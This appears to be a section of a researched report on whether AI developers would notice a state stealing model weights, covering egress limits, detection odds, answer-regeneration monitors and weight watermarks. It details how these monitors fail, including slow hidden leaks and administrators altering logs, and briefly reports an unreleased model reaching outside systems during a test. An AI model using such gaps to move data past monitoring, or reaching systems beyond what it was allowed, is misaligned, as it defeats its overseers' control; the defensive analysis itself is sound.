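Anthropic has published the most specific list of controls. Both of its 2026 risk reports name ten, most of which are barriers. For example, a second employee has to approve access to weights, only approved programs can run on staff computers, and privileged accounts have to sign in again every hour. Two of the ten are explicitly about noticing a theft. Central monitoring looks for anomalies in collected logs, and egress limits would slow a large transfer and make it easier to detect.

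The list doesn't show how well either works. In the August edition, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls without indicating which six. Anthropic had good reason to, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but the redactions leave readers unable to judge whether the monitoring has gaps like those in the monitoring of its agents.

OpenAI and Meta have revealed less. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology "as a matter of national importance". Constantin's summary of the newspaper's November investigation mentions turnstiles, tented areas inside offices, recruits from the CIA, and a former FBI official as head of corporate security. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter. These measures make spying harder, but they don't show whether either company would notice someone stealing a copy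 of its weights.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend security levels based on RAND's for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. These levels are meant to prevent theft, and the framework sets no target for how quickly Google should detect it. Google has the longest relevant experience, having rebuilt its security after the 2009 intrusion, but it still took 560 days to notice an employee uploading its files.

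Developers are better at detecting misuse of the services they run. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report covers hackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes how the company disrupted each operation. Anthropic has also caught attackers using customers' stolen accounts or API keys, in several cases only by comparing many requests over time. For this purpose, it now plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep none. These measures would not help against someone running a stolen copy of a model.

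Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at several providers, some with weaker security than others, which gives an intruder more places to try. It also argues that as its defences against distillation and misuse improve, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

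## Whether a theft of model weights would be noticed

No AI developer has published a test of whether it would catch a state copying its weights. The next best approach is to work out what the developer's staff could see during the copying and what outsiders might see later.

The weights are a large file, which makes their theft easier to notice. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make it up), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. But a connection of one gigabit a second, which many offices have, can carry a terabyte in about 2 hours and 13 minutes. The State Department noticed Storm-0558 in roughly two days, which would have been much too late to stop the copying. Unless something slows the transfer, it makes little difference whether an intruder's dwell time is 14 days or 393.

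### How slowly a terabyte would have to leave

An egress limit can slow the transfer. For the copying to outlast a given dwell time, the limit has to be lower than the size of the file divided by that time in seconds. For 14 days, this is

10¹² bytes ÷ (14 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 827,000 bytes a second,

or about 830 kilobytes a second. The other dwell times work the same way.

| Dwell time to outlast | Seconds | Highest outbound rate | Data per day |
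|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median, all Mandiant cases) | 1,209,600 | 830 KB a second | 71 GB |
| 122 days (median, espionage) | 10,540,800 | 95 KB a second | 8.2 GB |
| 393 days (average, BRICKSTORM) | 33,955,200 | 29 KB a second | 2.5 GB |

These rates are very low. The first limit would support only one high-definition video stream, which uses about 625 kilobytes a second, and the last would support only one music stream.

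A company that serves models to millions of people sends out far more than this. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That comes to 3 terabytes a day, or 35 megabytes a second, so every eight hours the company sends out text equal in size to the model. The 14-day limit is 2.4% of that traffic, and the 393-day limit is less than 0.1%. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower figure, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. Even 300 gigabytes a day would be four times what the 14-day limit allows.

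A stolen terabyte would be much harder to notice if each user also received one image and half an hour of audio a day, because total traffic would then be about 3,000 terabytes a day. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model separate from those that send out images and audio, so that the model servers never need as much bandwidth.

A developer could apply these limits to systems that hold weights but don't serve customers, such as storage and training clusters. It couldn't apply them to all its outbound traffic and stay in business, so the servers that answer customers need a different kind of check.

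The right limit also depends on the size of the file. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", and a three-terabyte model allows limits three times as high as a one-terabyte model would. But Brown and colleagues found that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards can compress the weights much further than engineers normally would, which in their calculations cuts a theft from months to days. A developer that bases its limit on the full file size is therefore probably setting it too high.

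### The chance of an alarm before the copy is complete

Half of the espionage intrusions in Mandiant's data lasted longer than 122 days, so a limit of 95 kilobytes a second would give the developer only about an even chance of catching the thief in time. Brown and colleagues calculate the chance that a theft lasting T days goes unnoticed as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection on each day and is assumed to stay constant.

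They set p, the daily probability of detection, at 0.1%, which implies a median dwell time of 693 days. Mandiant's median of 122 days implies a p of about 0.57%. The table compares the two values for a one-terabyte model.

| Time to copy | Average rate | Chance of detection first, if the median is 122 days | Chance of detection first, at 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11.6 MB a second | 0.6% | 0.1% |
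| 14 days | 830 KB a second | 8% | 1% |
| 122 days | 95 KB a second | 50% | 11% |
| 200 days | 58 KB a second | 68% | 18% |
| 393 days | 29 KB a second | 89% | 33% |

It is hard to say which column is closer to the truth. Mandiant's median leaves out intrusions that nobody found, so the average victim's real daily chance of detecting an intrusion is probably below 0.57%. But a thief who sends data out of a guarded system every day should be easier to notice than one who occasionally reads email, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores this difference.

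The intruder also needs time to find the weights. If that takes 70 days, as in the invented timeline of the software firm, the developer has about a 33% chance of catching the intruder before the copying starts, given the 122-day median. An alarm halfway through the copying would still help a lot, since Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole.

### Controls that could reveal the copying

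Anthropic explained its egress limits most fully in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It called the limits preliminary and hoped eventually to lower them enough that even an intruder with extensive control of its systems would struggle to get the weights out before being noticed. Its published descriptions do not give the rate, so nobody outside the company can place it in the table above.

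To introduce the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says improved detection. This may be as useful as the limits themselves, because a cap on known exits doesn't restrict an unknown one, and Anthropic's test environments had an internet connection that nobody knew about for months. Anthropic also tests some of its barriers automatically, according to its *Sabotage Risk Report*. For example, if two machines should not be able to send each other traffic, a test checks that they can't.

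Under two-person approval, an employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a colleague's consent. The permission expires automatically. Security staff can compare the approved requests with the records of who read the weights, and any access without a matching request needs an explanation.

OpenAI has published less about its controls. Its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes blocking all outbound connections from its research systems except those on an approved list. In December 2025 the company named egress controls and monitoring among its defences (*OpenAI Warns Its New Models Pose High Security Risk*). The following August it was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls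 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). OpenAI had publicly described both controls before that incident, so a published list of controls is weak evidence that they work.

| Control | What staff might see during a theft | Who describes using it |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | A transfer that hits the cap or continues for weeks | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Approved outbound routes only | A blocked connection to an unfamiliar address | OpenAI |
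| Two-person approval | Access with no request behind it, or a request that makes no sense | Anthropic |
| Monitoring of access to weights | An account or machine that does not normally open these files | Anthropic |
| Few approved storage places | An attempt to save the weights somewhere else | Anthropic |
| Decoys | Someone opening a file or system that no employee needs | Anthropic |

Alerts on reading weight files are most useful where people seldom read the files, such as in an archive of older models. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that weights must be online and decrypted before use. Servers load them whenever they start, and researchers need them for experiments. If every one of these events set off an alert, security teams would soon ignore the alerts, as they already ignore thousands of false alarms.

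Two-person approval also depends on the second person paying attention. Anthropic found that its employees' review of commands written by its coding agent was weak even against simple disguises, probably because almost everything they reviewed was harmless. People who approve access to weights every week could easily stop paying close attention too.

### Checking the model's answers

The servers that answer customers must send data out, so an intruder who controls one could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Since 2025 researchers have measured how well a developer could detect this.

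*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a method for detecting weight theft by regenerating a model's answers on a second, trusted server. A model chooses each token (word fragment) partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, the trusted server should produce the same answer, so a token that differs is a reason for suspicion. However, tiny rounding differences between machines can also change a token when the choice is close. The paper reports at least one such mismatch in 41% to 87% of harmless answers, depending on the model.

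Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for one model with 30 billion parameters, an intruder could still hide data amounting to less than 0.5% of the traffic if the developer checked answers in this way. A service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then leak at most 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least 200 days instead of one. A limit of 58 kilobytes a second would slow the theft equally, but with the checks customers still get their answers at full speed. The benefit shrinks as the service grows. With 3 terabytes of text a day, the same 0.5% would be 15 gigabytes, and the theft would take about 67 days.

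Slowing a thief down is easier than raising a reliable alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a simple version of the detection rule from Rinberg and colleagues, which raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This version raised false alarms on nearly every stream of harmless answers and completely missed one of the two kinds of attack. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many answers, so the results are a fair criticism of the simple version but not of the whole idea.

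The newer method adds up weak evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that is hard to blame on rounding, and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. For harmless traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to rise. Four suspicious answers in a row would take it to about 915, above the alarm threshold of 200.

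A score that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring goes on. Allowing for a possible error in q, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, which is much better for a security team than thousands of false alarms a day. The real method averages seven such scores and sets λ from earlier answers.

When the attacker did not know the seed, the method raised an alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch. Detection then depended on the model and on how fast the data leaked, and the method still had not detected some of the slowest leaks after 250 answers.

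Those slow leaks carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens. The service with 100 million users would need more than a year to produce that much text, even if the intruder controlled every answer it sent. Compression would shorten that time. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such a leak could still carry small secrets, such as passwords.

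All four models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the guarantee against false alarms holds only while the prompts and the serving software resemble those used to set q. Both change constantly in a busy commercial service. But Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, that it has a prototype running on its live service that checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. It has also begun digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. It has not yet published how well the prototype detects an attack.

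### The case that a developer would notice

An AI developer has only a handful of top models and knows a state would want their weights, so it can build its monitoring around them. Cloudflare, by contrast, had 11,904 code repositories to protect and could not have watched each one closely.

The machines that hold the weights are also more predictable than an office network. Brown and colleagues point out that an inference server, which runs the model for users, does one job and sends its output in a consistent format. Anything else leaving the server should stand out, although demand for a popular model varies enough to hide some changes in traffic volume.

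Developers also have money and a strong motive to detect theft. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs. The company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI models to analyse them for signs of intruders and disloyal insiders. If this works, it would help prevent alerts from going unread, as they did in CISA's tests, because a model can read every one.

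With these controls in place, an intruder who simply copied a whole model out of storage would probably set off an alarm. But the alarm might come too late, because at full speed the copying takes only a couple of hours. Egress limits matter more than the other controls because they give people time to react.

### The case that it would not

The weights of a commercial model are stored in several places. Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service, and a version for the US government runs in two of Amazon's classified clouds. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than its cloud providers. The argument is about preventing theft, but it also applies to detecting it, since a theft from a provider's machine may leave traces only in the provider's logs.

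Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent protections, including audit logs and regular penetration tests. These requirements help, but a contract can't guarantee that anyone reads the logs. Microsoft, one of these partners, still doesn't know when or how Storm-0558 took its signing key. According to Anthropic, the faulty set-up that connected Claude to the internet during tests was also in a third party's environment.

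The number of places from which weights could be stolen is growing. Anthropic is building its own data centres and added goals for their physical security in October 2026. Egress limits restrict only data sent over the network, so they would not stop someone from walking out with a drive.

Large transfers of weights are also part of normal business. If a model runs at 20 sites and the developer updates it every two months, there are 120 authorised transfers a year, each as large as a theft. An alarm for any terabyte-sized transfer would go off about every three days, and someone would have to check each transfer against the release schedule. This is possible, but it is the sort of dull task that people stop doing carefully. The 8 gigabytes that a federal agency's tools missed during CISA's test would be about one day's allowance under the 122-day limit.

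An intruder with administrator rights is the hardest problem for a defender. Every control in the table relies on records, and administrators of the systems that collect those records can usually change them. State groups have deleted logs before. If the same accounts control the weights, the egress limits and the logs, an intruder who takes over those accounts could defeat all three. Keeping a second set of records under someone else's control would help. Isolating the network would also help, but Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that this would be feasible for its work within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon.

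Anthropic's deadline for its broad effort to harden its systems is July 2027. Until then, almost any thief would probably be noticed, but a patient state group with administrator access seems more likely than not to escape notice. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the information that would settle the question, such as the actual egress rate or how long it took to catch a staged theft.

### Which outsiders could raise the alarm

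Copying model weights does not affect the developer's customers, so they would not be in a position to notice the theft as the State Department noticed Storm-0558. An outside warning would have to come from someone who could observe the developer's network, the intruders, or the stolen copy.

A developer's cloud provider could be the first to notice a theft. It measures how much data leaves each customer's systems, because it charges for it, and it keeps records that an intruder inside the developer's accounts may be unable to alter. If the developer has told the provider what normal traffic looks like, a warning could come within hours. Otherwise the theft might appear only as an unusual charge on the monthly bill, possibly weeks later. Since the data would probably be encrypted, the provider would see how much left and where it went, but not what it was. It also would not see the theft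 of copies stored outside its own systems.

A security firm following traces from another victim would be more likely to find the intruder than the theft itself. Finding the intruder could take as long as it did at SolarWinds, or longer if the group leaves different traces at every victim, as the one behind BRICKSTORM does. The developer would then need records that go back far enough to show whether the weights were stolen.

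Intelligence agencies might detect the theft from the receiving end. An agency that is watching the server where the files arrive could notice during the theft. It could also learn from an intercepted message or a human source that a foreign laboratory has a model it did not train, but that might take years. The agency might also keep quiet to protect its source.

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest that the US government share more intelligence with AI developers and offer them access to its penetration tests and staff vetting. They expect such voluntary cooperation to achieve less than binding security standards, because only some firms would take part. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also calls for government and companies to share more information with each other. Government penetration tests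 might be the most useful of these ideas for detection, because they could show whether a developer notices a staged theft without requiring it to publish its weaknesses.

### Recognising a stolen model in use

The last chance to discover a theft would come when someone uses the copy. Whether anyone could recognise the copy depends mostly on what the thief does with it.

If the thief published the weights, the developer could confirm the theft the same day by comparing the files with its own. A state that stole a model for its own advantage would have little reason to publish it.

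If the thief offered the model to the public under another name, outsiders could test it by asking it questions. Rinberg and colleagues describe two published methods that do this without access to the service's machines. One sends the same questions many times to a trusted copy and to the service, then checks statistically whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. The other checks how the service's answers rank among those expected from the trusted copy. Researchers designed these tests to find out whether a provider is running the model it advertises, but a developer could also use them on a competitor it suspects of theft.

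A close match between a suspect service's answers and the original model's would be strong evidence of theft if the thief had not changed the model. Further training or different instructions would change the answers, so a mismatch would not rule out theft. Resemblance can also come from distillation, which doesn't require the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. If a rival's model behaved like Claude and Anthropic's records of its own service showed no sign of distillation, a theft of weights would become a more likely explanation, though still far from proven.

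A hidden mark in the weights would be better evidence. Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit message across randomly chosen numbers in one layer of a model. The message records where and when the developer made that copy, and adding it took a tenth of a second. Further training on 1.2 million tokens damaged up to 3% of the mark's raw bits, but error correction recovered the whole message. They did not test whether someone could remove the mark on purpose.

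A developer could use such a mark to identify which data centre the stolen copy came from and the earliest date the thief could have taken it. But the developer needs the stolen file itself to read the mark, and querying the model through a website isn't enough. The mark would therefore help mainly if the copy leaked or if police or an intelligence agency obtained it.

A government could also keep the model to itself and use it to analyse intelligence, write hacking tools or speed up its own research. The developer would then have no public service to test and no file to examine. It might notice that a rival country's models had improved suspiciously fast, but hard work, distillation or stolen research ideas could also explain that. It would depend on its own records or a spy to discover the theft, and might never find out.
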